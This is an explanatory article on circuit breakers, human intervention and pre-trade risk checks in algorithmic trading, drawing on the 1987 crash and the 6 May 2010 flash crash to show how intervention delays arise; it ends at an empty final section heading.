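# Circuit breakers and human controls in algorithmic trading: intervening after automated activity has moved prices

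## Automated trading, and who can stop it

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or restricts trading when a price or an index moves by a set amount. US exchanges adopted their first ones in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, had its worst one-day percentage fall. Circuit breakers work alongside human controls, which let staff at trading firms, brokers and exchanges reject orders, switch off a program or close a market. Both now deal mainly with algorithmic trading, in which a computer program sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. Algorithms accounted for 92% of the volume traded in US stocks in 2019 and human brokers for the other 8%, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

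Most of these controls respond to trades that have already happened. The intervention delay is the time between the start of harmful automated activity and when a control takes effect. During this delay, the program keeps trading and prices can keep moving.

### How one order moves a price

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) report in *Limit Order Books* that more than half of the world's financial markets use an order book, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at an exchange, ranked by price. Traders add to the list with limit orders, which state the worst price the trader will accept and wait if nobody will meet it. A market order trades at once against the best waiting orders. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them.

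Market makers are firms that keep limit orders on both sides of the book. They buy at the bid, sell at the ask and earn the spread, but they risk buying from someone who knows something they don't. Their orders supply much of a market's liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s.

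A hypothetical stock has a bid of $50.00 and an ask of $50.02. A fund sends a market order to sell 4,000 shares, but buyers want only 300 at the best price, so the remaining 3,700 sell at progressively lower bids.

| Buyers' price | Shares buyers want | Shares sold, full book | Shares sold, after cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $49.99 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $49.97 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
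| $49.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none (order gone) |
| $49.50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | none (order gone) |
| $49.00 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| $48.00 | 3,000 | 0 | 500 |

With the full book, the fund receives $49.78 a share on average, and the last trade is at $49.50, 1% below the first. The next buyer is bidding $49.00, so the spread has widened from two cents to $1.02. This can happen without any news about the company. According to *Behind the price* (2017), a market order at least as large as the volume waiting at the best price moves the price mechanically.

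The last column shows what happens if the orders at $49.90 and $49.50 came from a market maker, who cancelled them just before the fund sold. Selling the same 4,000 shares now pushes the price down 4%, to $48.00.

Real price jumps seem to resemble that last column. Henrichs and colleagues searched trading in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and again in 2021 for moves of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. The biggest jumps in quoted prices tended to come with small trading volumes, and on average the spread had widened before the move began. They think the most likely mechanism is a brief shortage of liquidity that starts with cancelled limit orders, but they lacked the full order-book data to confirm it.

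### Machine time and human time

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that a person has usually already made. It cuts a large order into small pieces and sends them over minutes or hours, so that no single piece reaches far into the order book. The fund in the example could have sold 200 shares at a time and waited for new buyers between sales. In currency markets, the use of these algorithms has grown as trading has become more fragmented and automated, according to the Bank for International Settlements report *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020).

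High-frequency trading has no precise legal definition. Many people use the term for algorithmic trading that places orders within tiny fractions of a second, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) explains. Arbitrage programs look for price gaps between related assets. In index arbitrage, a program compares a basket of shares with index futures, which are contracts on the index's later value. If the futures are cheap relative to the shares, the program buys futures and sells shares. These trades close the gap and carry a fall in the futures market over to the stock market. The categories overlap, since a high-frequency firm may make markets with one program and run arbitrage with another.

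The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits algorithms with improving liquidity in normal conditions, but also cites studies in which some types made periods of stress worse. For example, Aldridge notes that high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash of 6 May 2010 but amplified it as liquidity disappeared.

An execution algorithm may take all afternoon to finish its task, but arbitrage programs race each other to trade at a stale price. On the London Stock Exchange those races last microseconds, according to research that Aldridge summarises. Exchanges have long been fast enough for such races. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) mentions a Singapore Exchange system with an advertised average response time of under 90 microseconds. A person waiting for a signal with a finger on a button needs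 roughly a quarter of a second to press it. In that time, a system with a 90-microsecond response could answer nearly 2,800 orders, one after another.

Supervising a trading program is much slower than pressing a button, because someone has to notice an alarm, work out whether the program or the market is behaving oddly, and find the right control. Even if noticing takes only ten seconds, deciding a minute and acting five seconds, the total is 75 seconds, fifty times the maximum length of the price jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied. The supervisor may also start late, because trade reports can lag. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) charts half a second of trading in one stock, Suncor, and shows a delay between trades on individual exchanges and the system-wide report of them, with several successive trades appearing in the report at the same instant.

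Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 of these jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. There was a short squeeze that week, in which traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy. Without that day, 2021 still had 969 jumps that were over before anyone could have stepped in.

Trading systems send too many orders for people to watch one by one. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) recently processed more than a trillion messages in a day, for the third time in its history (Basar, 2026, *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*). Messages include new orders, changes and cancellations as well as trades. A trillion messages spread evenly over a regular session of six and a half hours would be about 43 million a second. People therefore watch summaries and alarms, and they will soon have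 to do so overnight. NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe and two smaller exchanges plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*).

### Who can intervene

Four parties can step in, each with a different view of the market and a different set of controls.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
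| Trading firm | Its own programs, orders, positions and intentions | One program or all of its own orders, for example with a kill switch, which cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |
| Broker | The orders that clients send through it, but not those they send elsewhere | A client's orders, ideally before they reach the exchange |
| Exchange | Every order in its own book and the member firm that sent it | One firm's access, one stock, or all trading on the exchange |
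| Regulator | Records from many firms and markets, mostly after the event | Trading in a stock or across markets, by formal order |

Staff at the fund in the example know the most about the order, including whether they meant to sell 4,000 shares, but they can halt only their own selling. Exchange staff can halt everyone's trading, but they see only a valid order from a member firm, with no explanation.

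The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate the October 1987 crash, found that stock exchanges could identify the broker in a trade, and whether the broker was acting for itself or for someone else, but not the customer. Futures clearinghouses, which settle futures trades, could identify the customer. The missing information was a serious problem during the crash, and the task force wanted every major exchange to record the final customer and the time of each trade so that officials in a crisis could work out who was selling.

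Such gaps in oversight persisted after the 1980s. When the futures exchange group CME bought the trading company NEX in 2018, it became able to see most trading in US government bonds and the futures on them. No regulator could do the same, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*.

### Why a price trigger comes late

A circuit breaker compares the current price with a reference price, such as the previous day's close, and activates when the difference reaches a threshold, regardless of who is selling or why. Current US rules use price bands for single stocks and index triggers for the whole market. Because a circuit breaker relies only on prices, it cannot activate until the price has moved.

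Suppose a breaker halts a stock after a 5% fall. If the price drops by 0.1% a minute, the halt comes after 50 minutes. If it drops by 1% a second, the halt comes after five seconds. In both cases people have traded at every price on the way down. If the halt itself takes another second to take effect, the slow fall barely changes, but the fast one becomes a fall of 6%. As a rough formula:

total fall = threshold + (speed of the fall × time the halt needs to take effect)

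Faster machinery shrinks only the second term and leaves the threshold in place. A faulty program can do a good deal of damage without moving the price far enough to reach that threshold. Neither version of the 4,000-share sale would trigger a 5% breaker, although the second cost the seller about $3,000 compared with selling every share at $50.00.

Robert Kirby, a member of a presidential task force, argued for a lower threshold in May 1988, when another government panel proposed halting trading after the Dow fell 250 points, about 12% at the time. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he told the Los Angeles Times (*‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*). Kirby preferred a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall, or roughly 5%, so that pauses would become routine.

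The argument against acting so early is that trading data may not show whether a price moved because of news or a fault. Suppose the fund sold its 4,000 shares because it had just read that the company's main product was unsafe, or suppose it meant to sell 400 and a program added a zero. The order book would show the same trades at the same prices. In the first case, a halt traps people who have good reason to sell and delays a price that everyone else needs to know. In the second, it protects buyers and sellers from a price produced by a mistake. A low threshold catches more faults but also interrupts more ordinary repricing.

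Market makers, who risk their own money, cannot tell whether a burst of selling comes from better-informed traders, so they can protect themselves by quoting worse prices or cancelling their orders. The order book may then thin out well before anyone has established the cause of the selling.

Price movements after a jump can help show whether news caused it. After most of the jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied, the price at first stayed at the extreme it had reached. After a few, it recovered within a single trade, which suggests there was no news. It usually became clear within 50 to 100 trades whether a stock would recover almost fully or only in part. This helps investigators but is of little use in deciding whether to halt trading, because the jump is over by then. A price that stays down does not prove that there was news, because buyers may have kept away. Better evidence usually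 comes from outside the order book, from a company announcement or a telephone call to the firm that sent the orders, and people need time to collect it.

### October 1987 and the first circuit breakers

The crash that led to circuit breakers involved both news and mechanical selling. In mid-October 1987, the US government reported an unexpectedly large trade deficit, which pushed interest rates up, and a congressional committee proposed taxes that made company takeovers less attractive. Share prices fell, and the task force concluded that this first decline set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by institutions using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as the market drops to limit losses. Other investors expected those sales and sold ahead of them, which prompted the portfolio insurers to sell again.

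On Monday 19 October the Dow fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Index arbitrage spread the selling pressure from futures to shares until around midday, when the NYSE's automated order system became too overloaded for arbitrageurs to use. Prices in the two markets then diverged, and both markets nearly went into free fall.

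This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Portfolio insurers were following their strategy, which assumed that there would be buyers. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity" because the market could absorb limited selling by any one investor, but not massive selling by many at once. Only 3% of publicly traded US shares changed hands between 13 and 19 October, yet the value of all US shares dropped by about $1 trillion.

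Computerised trading took much of the blame for the crash. The NYSE defined program trading as index arbitrage or any coordinated purchase or sale of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more. The task force proposed joint circuit breakers for stocks, futures and options rather than a ban. It argued that halts had happened anyway, as order systems jammed and exchanges suspended individual stocks and some options and futures without coordination. A planned pause would give firms time to settle their debts, attract buyers by publicising the imbalance of orders, and make it harder for large investors to believe that they could always sell huge amounts quickly. NYSE chairman John Phelan supported much of the task force's analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*.

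The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in October 1988. A fall in the Dow of 250 points (about 12%) from the previous close would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points (about 20%) would stop it for two hours. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) later explained that the SEC intended the halts to replace chaotic stops in trading with orderly ones, not to keep prices from reaching new levels.

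The circuit breakers' thresholds were fixed in points, so they represented smaller percentage falls as the Dow rose. By 1996 the 250-point threshold was equal to a 4.5% fall, and raising the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997 did not keep up with the index. The circuit breakers were first triggered on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall (4.54%) halted trading for half an hour at 2:36 p.m., and soon after trading resumed, a 550-point fall closed the market for the day. The Working Group's staff found no sign of systemic stress and judged the first halt unnecessary. In April 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

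The NYSE had meanwhile tried a second approach, Rule 80A, which restricted index arbitrage programs once the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous close. Under the version in force from 1990, on a falling day the programs could sell a stock only at a price above the last one, or equal to it if the most recent price change had been upward. This "collar" was meant to slow the programs without stopping the market. A companion rule, the "sidecar", held program orders in a separate file for five minutes after a 12-point fall in index futures. It triggered 37 times in 1997 alone, and the orders it collected never showed an imbalance large enough to justify halting a stock.

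The evidence for the collar was thin. Of the four statistical studies that the Working Group's staff reviewed, one found that the rule cut index arbitrage volume by as much as two-thirds, but the two with the most data found only weak to moderate effects on volatility. Rising share prices also made the 50-point trigger more sensitive. The collar came into force 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). The NYSE switched to a 2% trigger in 1999, after which the collar rarely came into force, and filed to abolish the rule in October 2007. By then it had concluded that the collar neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that it made little sense to restrict index arbitrage when so many other automated strategies had emerged.

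## Measuring the delay: the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. At its lowest point the Dow was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME paused trading in its main share-index futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to rise immediately afterwards. Some shares kept falling for another two minutes, and one traded at a single cent. Trading records for this "flash crash" are timed to the second, so they show where the delay came from.

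### The parts of a delay

It takes time to detect a faulty program, decide what to do and stop it. If the trouble has reached other markets, the protection has to cover them too.

intervention delay = detection + decision + action + spread

Suppose a fund's selling program starts to malfunction. An alarm sounds after 40 seconds, the supervisor spends 90 seconds working out the cause, and switching the program off takes 5 seconds. By then, arbitrage firms have spread the fall from futures to shares, and the stock exchange needs another 45 seconds to halt trading in those shares. The total delay is three minutes. A faster switch could save at most five seconds, while a rule that stopped the program as soon as the alarm sounded would save a minute and a half.

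An automatic rule saves decision time because people made the decision when they wrote the rule. It does not speed up detection if the signal that triggers it comes late.

### A program that sold faster as trading grew

The crash centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 at the time. Prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis, and buy orders were already thinning out.

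At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. This account comes from the 30 September 2010 final report on the crash by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of it in *The Flash Crash*, their study of trading that day. The staff did not name the seller, but an Associated Press source identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010).

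The company used an execution algorithm with one instruction, to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time:

contracts to sell this minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

In a calm market this is a sensible way to sell a large order, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The same company had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that accounted for price and time. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

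Volume figures from CME Group show how the pace changed. The last column applies the 9% rule to the average minute in each period.

| Time (p.m.) | E-Minis traded | Average per minute | 9% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |

If trading was even within each period, a program following the rule would have sold about 37,700 contracts by 2:45. The staff report gives the actual figure as about 35,000, so this estimate is close. After 2:40, the program was selling more than three times as fast as it had at the start, while the price was falling.

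Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency firms trading with one another, not from new buyers. High-frequency firms, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs each bought some of the first contracts, but the high-frequency firms rarely held more than a few thousand contracts combined. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings. There were too few outside buyers, so they then began buying contracts from one another and reselling them.

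A contract that passes through five firms in a minute adds five contracts to the volume, although only the last firm still holds it. If 2,000 contracts are traded this way, the volume rises by 10,000 and the program sells an extra 900 contracts in the next minute. Those sales push the price down and set off more trading, which raises the program's target again. In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

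### Where the time went

The staff report and CME's figures give this sequence, in Eastern time:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins, and the E-Mini loses about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 | The E-Mini starts to fall by a further 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The E-Mini reaches its low of 1,056 and CME's pause begins |
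| 2:45:33 | Futures trading restarts, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45:47 | 3M shares reach their low of $67.98 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach their low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at $0.01 |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

The futures pause came 13 minutes and 28 seconds after the sell program started, but only 4 minutes and 28 seconds after the steep fall began. The longer figure is the better measure of the delay if the program was harmful from the start, and the shorter one is better if the program was an ordinary hedge until the market could no longer absorb it.

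Nearly all of that time went on detection. CME's pause, called Stop Logic, guarded against chains of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a level the trader has chosen, and in a thin market each one can push the price down far enough to activate the next. CME's system paused trading if filling the stop orders would move the E-Mini's price by more than six points, or about 0.6%, in either direction. For example, if the last trade was at 1,062 and filling stop orders at 1,061, 1,059 and 1,057 would take the price down eight points to 1,054, the system paused trading first. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

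Deciding and acting took almost no time because the rule was already in the software. But Stop Logic was designed to detect a sudden gap in prices, and the E-Mini had fallen by about 3%, or some 33 points, by the end of 2:44 without triggering it. CME's other limits were no better suited to the problem. They capped a single order at 2,000 contracts and rejected sell orders priced more than 12 points below the last price, but the program split its sales into small orders.

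The crash did not trigger the market-wide halt. Under the rules at the time, a 10% fall in the Dow would halt trading only if it happened before 2:30 p.m. (Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, 2011). After 2:30, only a 20% fall would halt trading, and the market would then close for the day. The Dow fell about 9%, which was too little to reach the 10% threshold, and that threshold had stopped applying two minutes before the program started. CME's price limits for index futures also began at 10%.

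Staff at the company doing the selling were best placed to act earlier. They would have found no malfunction, because the program was following its instructions. A useful alarm would have had to compare the program's sales with the price or with the number of waiting buyers, and the instructions covered neither. The committee questioned whether firms should ever let a large-order algorithm trade far below the current price without a pause for human review.

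Regulators could only investigate the crash afterwards. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CFTC and SEC staff wrote that trading took place in microseconds but that collecting the records was neither standardised nor fully automated. They published their final report almost five months after the crash.

### Why buyers withdrew

By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders for the E-Mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Trading averaged about 920 contracts a second over the next five minutes, a pace that would have used up those orders in little more than a second.

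Market makers limit how much they hold because they lose money on their holdings when the price falls. Once they reach the limit, they have to sell before they can buy again. This alone can empty one side of an order book, even if every firm is acting as it does on a normal day.

In the stock market, many firms' own safety controls also stopped their trading automatically when prices moved too far. The committee noted that many of these systems then needed a review and a manual reset by senior staff. Firms therefore stopped trading quickly but were slow to decide whether to return. The controls protected each firm, but the market lost that firm's buy orders while its managers looked into the problem.

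According to the final staff report, those managers were cautious for several reasons. They had to check their losses and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because prices were falling in so many securities at once. Others suspected that the prices were wrong.

Late data made that suspicion reasonable. The public feed that combines quotes and trades from all US stock venues lagged on 6 May. Futures prices dropped by 1.7% in the last 15 seconds of their fall. At that speed, a quote delayed by ten seconds would have been about 1.1% too high. A firm comparing the public feed with a faster private one could not easily tell whether it was seeing a real fall, a fault in the data or a chance to trade. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee concluded that the delays did not change trade prices but were one reason many electronic traders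 withdrew.

Buyers also did not know which trades would stand. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $10 during the crash and resells them at $15. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm owes 1,000 shares that it no longer has, and may have to buy them at $30. This possibility makes it risky to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

### Futures recovered while shares kept falling

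Index arbitrage spread the fall in futures prices to shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and often follow an index. This helped absorb the selling in futures by moving it to the stock market.

CME's pause covered only the futures. When futures prices began to recover, many stock-market firms were still out of the market, and there were few buyers for individual shares. About 86% of securities had a low for the day that was less than 10% below their 2:40 price, and the rest fell further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

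Some prices fell to a cent because of stub quotes. Market makers that were required to display both a bid and an offer could comply by setting a bid so low, or an offer so high, that they never expected anyone to trade at it. Once the real bids were gone, a market order to sell could execute at the stub bid. According to the preliminary findings, ETFs made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more.

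Differences between exchanges' rules may have made the price falls worse. The NYSE had a rule that slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move, to give buyers time to arrive, but other venues kept trading it at full speed. The NYSE slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, and both shares kept falling elsewhere for more than a minute. CME Group suggested that orders had moved to venues with fewer buyers. That may explain the falls in those two stocks, but not the fall in 3M, which by CME's own times reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed it. CFTC and SEC staff heard both that the slowdowns had driven orders away and that they had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

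Accenture's share price fell to one cent 2 minutes and 26 seconds after the futures low. The spread part of the delay had no clear end for that stock, because no single control covered every venue where it traded. Regulators and exchanges introduced pauses for individual stocks within weeks.

### The dispute over the cause

The final staff report traced the start of the crash to the sell program. CME Group (2010) objected in a statement on 1 October. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the seller was trading. It also said the market had been weak well before the program started.

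The percentages are weak evidence of the program's effect, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will have a share of around 9% however much damage it does. Volume also counts the same contract every time it changes hands, so it is better to compare the program's sales with the amount that buyers were willing to keep. From 2:32 to 2:45, large long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and large long-term buyers bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, which was more than the whole gap, although other investors accounted for more than half of the selling.

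CME's argument about timing was better. The program sold about 40,000 contracts after the low, while the price was rising. Its sales alone cannot explain the crash, since they did not stop the recovery once buyers had returned. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). He said the sale shocked a market that was already nervous and losing liquidity.

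Kirilenko and colleagues examined who was buying and selling, using CME records that identified more than 15,000 trading accounts. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. They counted an account as an intermediary if it traded throughout the day while keeping small holdings. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers.

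On any of the four days, the high-frequency traders together held at most about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers at most 1,500. The sell program was more than 12 times as large as these two maximums combined. The researchers compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship changed for market makers during the crash, but for high-frequency traders it stayed much the same as on the previous days while the price was falling.

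This is evidence against the idea that high-frequency firms caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but their ordinary behaviour still contributed to it. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped sharply. On normal days too, they were unusually quick to trade against orders at prices that were about to change. In the three days before the crash, they made 55% of the aggressive sales among the last 100 contracts traded before the best bid fell, compared with 34% at other times.

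The study used only completed trades, so it could not show the effect of orders that traders placed and then cancelled. In April 2015 US authorities announced charges over such orders against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. A large false sell order can make other traders expect a fall and lower their own prices.

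According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao ran a program for more than two hours on 6 May that kept large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the market moved. At times these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

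The CFTC alleged only that his orders contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, roughly a minute before the steep fall. The orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but they were no longer in the order book when the price fell fastest. His guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much the spoofing affected the market that day.

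The large sale into a thin market remains the best-supported explanation. The selling program was dangerous because it had no price limit, and the danger appeared within minutes because the firms on the other side had little capacity to absorb the sales.

### Did five seconds stop the fall?

CME's executives credited the pause with much of the recovery. In a June announcement from CME Group (2010), chief executive Craig Donohue argued that the pause had provided the opportunity to find liquidity at a crucial time. The advisory committee agreed that the pause had "worked effectively".

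The E-Mini reached its low in the second when the pause began, and its price steadied when trading restarted. The pause could plausibly have steadied the price, because the order book was almost empty and the pause let buy orders collect without sellers using them up at once.

The five-second pause cannot have worked by slowing the sell program much, because losing a twelfth of a minute's trading would have cut the program's next target by only about 8%. Selling continued, and prices recovered because buying increased sharply. Between 2:45 and 3:08, some long-term investors sold more than 110,000 contracts net, while others bought a similar amount.

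That buying might have come without the pause. The E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes with no obvious news to justify it, which made it look cheap. Stop Logic triggers only at extreme moments, when a rebound may already be close, so a recovery just after a pause is weak evidence that the pause caused it. Stop Logic had also triggered several times in the autumn of 2008, and a fairer test would compare what followed those pauses with what followed similar falls that just missed the trigger.

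The pause probably helped, but one event is not enough to measure how much. The circumstances also suited a short pause unusually well, since buyers needed only to notice a low price and send an order. Five seconds is far too short for people to check whether bad news is true. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee worried that only algorithms would have time to respond to a fall caused by news, and that one short pause might follow another. It recommended that regulators and exchanges consider a second, longer pause for cases when the first fails to attract buyers.

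### Would a duty to quote keep buyers in the market?

The E-Mini's intermediaries had no obligation to keep buying, but many stock exchanges pay designated market makers to display buy and sell prices throughout the day. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these market makers keep providing liquidity when prices fall sharply, using 2013 trading records for 37 large French stocks on Euronext Paris. The records showed which orders came from designated market makers, all of whom were also high-frequency traders.

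To find extreme falls, they calculated a score every second by dividing the recent trend in a stock's price by its recent volatility. A price that moves up and down without a clear trend scores close to zero, while a steady, fast fall gets a large negative score. They counted scores below about −4.9 as extreme and found 148 such falls, which typically lasted 9.5 minutes and averaged 1.35%. None triggered the exchange's own price limits.

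In 121 of the falls, which affected only one stock or a handful, the market makers bought while others sold. The other 27 were part of wider falls that hit 13 or 14 stocks at once, and in those the market makers joined the selling. Independent high-frequency firms sold in the middle of the fall and investment banks' market makers towards the end, while slower traders bought throughout. Prices also overshot by more in the wider falls, recovering afterwards by 0.78% on average, compared with 0.33% in the narrower ones.

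All 27 of the wider falls happened on two days, 17 April and 3 September, so they amount to two market episodes rather than 27 independent tests. The result still fits the problem market makers face. A market maker can treat a fall in one stock as a temporary shortage of buyers and hedge with other shares, but when many stocks fall together, the sellers are more likely to know something the market maker doesn't, and the other shares offer less protection.

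The contracts gave market makers plenty of room to withdraw. Market makers had to quote both buying and selling prices for 95% of the trading session. On a single day of eight and a half hours, the remaining 5% is about 25 minutes, more than twice the length of a typical extreme fall. They could also meet the requirement with quotes well away from the best price. They received lower fees and small rebates for quoting, but nothing extra for staying in the market when prices were collapsing.

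## Blocking faulty orders before they reach the exchange

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the exchange's order book. Only pre-trade controls can act before a price moves. They can still miss a large sale split into small orders, as CME's cap on order size did on 6 May 2010, because a limit on each order does not limit the total.

### The checks along an order's path

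An order usually passes through several systems, and each can run its own checks. A trader or a program enters the order in the firm's order management system. An execution algorithm may then split this "parent order" into smaller "child orders". A gateway at the firm or its broker sends these to the exchange, which adds them to the order book.

Suppose a fund wants to sell 4,000 shares at about $50. A maximum order size of 10,000 shares would block the order if a trader typed 40,000 by mistake. The firm also needs a maximum order value, because 10,000 shares of a $5,000 stock would be a $50 million order. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. A trader who typed a minimum price of $5 instead of $50 would be offering to sell for as little as $5, but a 5% collar would reject any price below $47.50.

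Other checks apply to many orders together. A position limit caps how much a firm or one of its desks can hold or owe, and a credit limit caps how much a client can trade through its broker. The gateway adds each new order to a running total and rejects it if the total would exceed the limit. A message-rate limit caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations in a given time. A duplicate-order check rejects orders that repeat earlier ones, since repetition may mean a program is stuck in a loop.

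The exchange runs the last checks. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, published by the UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to use price collars and maximum order sizes and values. But an exchange doesn't know how much the fund meant to sell or what it is selling elsewhere. Firms should therefore not rely only on the exchange's checks, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

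### When every order passes

Suppose the fund's algorithm sells the 4,000 shares in orders of 200. A bug stops it from recording completed sales, so it behaves as if it still had all 4,000 and sends another order every tenth of a second. After a minute it has sold 120,000 shares, 30 times too many, and pushed the price steadily down from $50 to $45. If the price then recovers to $50, buying back the extra 116,000 shares will cost about $300,000 more than the fund received for them, a loss larger than the $200,000 value of the order it meant to place.

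The table shows how each check would respond if it were the only one in use.

| Check | Limit | What the faulty program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 500 shares | Sends 200 at a time | Passes |
| Order value | $25,000 | Sends $10,000 or less at a time | Passes |
| Price collar | 2% from the last trade | Sells close to the last trade | Passes |
| Message rate | 50 a second | Sends 10 a second | Passes |
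| Price move since the first order | 3% | Pushes the price below $48.50 | Blocks after 18 seconds and 36,000 shares |
| Desk's total for the day | $1 million | Goes over with its 101st order | Blocks after 10 seconds and 20,000 shares |
| Total for the parent order | 4,000 shares | Goes over with its 21st order | Blocks after 2 seconds and 4,000 shares |

The price collar fails because its reference price falls along with the market. A duplicate-order check might fail too, since this algorithm sends many identical orders even when it works properly.

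The limit on the parent order works best because it stops the program at exactly the number of shares the fund wanted to sell. It works only if a separate system keeps the count, because the program's own count has broken. ESMA considers limits on child orders alone insufficient. It expects firms to limit the parent order as well, and to check the running total of child orders against it in case the algorithm starts to loop.

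The running total also has to cover every route to the market. If the desk used three gateways, each with its own $1 million limit, it could sell $3 million before all three blocked it. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (SEC staff, 2014) tells brokers with separate control systems to coordinate them.

The check in the table most likely to have interrupted the sell program of 6 May 2010 is the limit on how far the price had moved since the program started. A limit on the total would not have stopped it, because the program sold exactly as many contracts as its owner intended.

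### Hard blocks and warnings

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but often legitimate. For example, a fund that normally sells about 4,000 shares at a time might set a warning at 10,000 and a hard block at 50,000.

ESMA does not consider a limit a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and it says traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. It also recommends that dismissing a warning take some effort, such as retyping the order's details.

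### What the law requires

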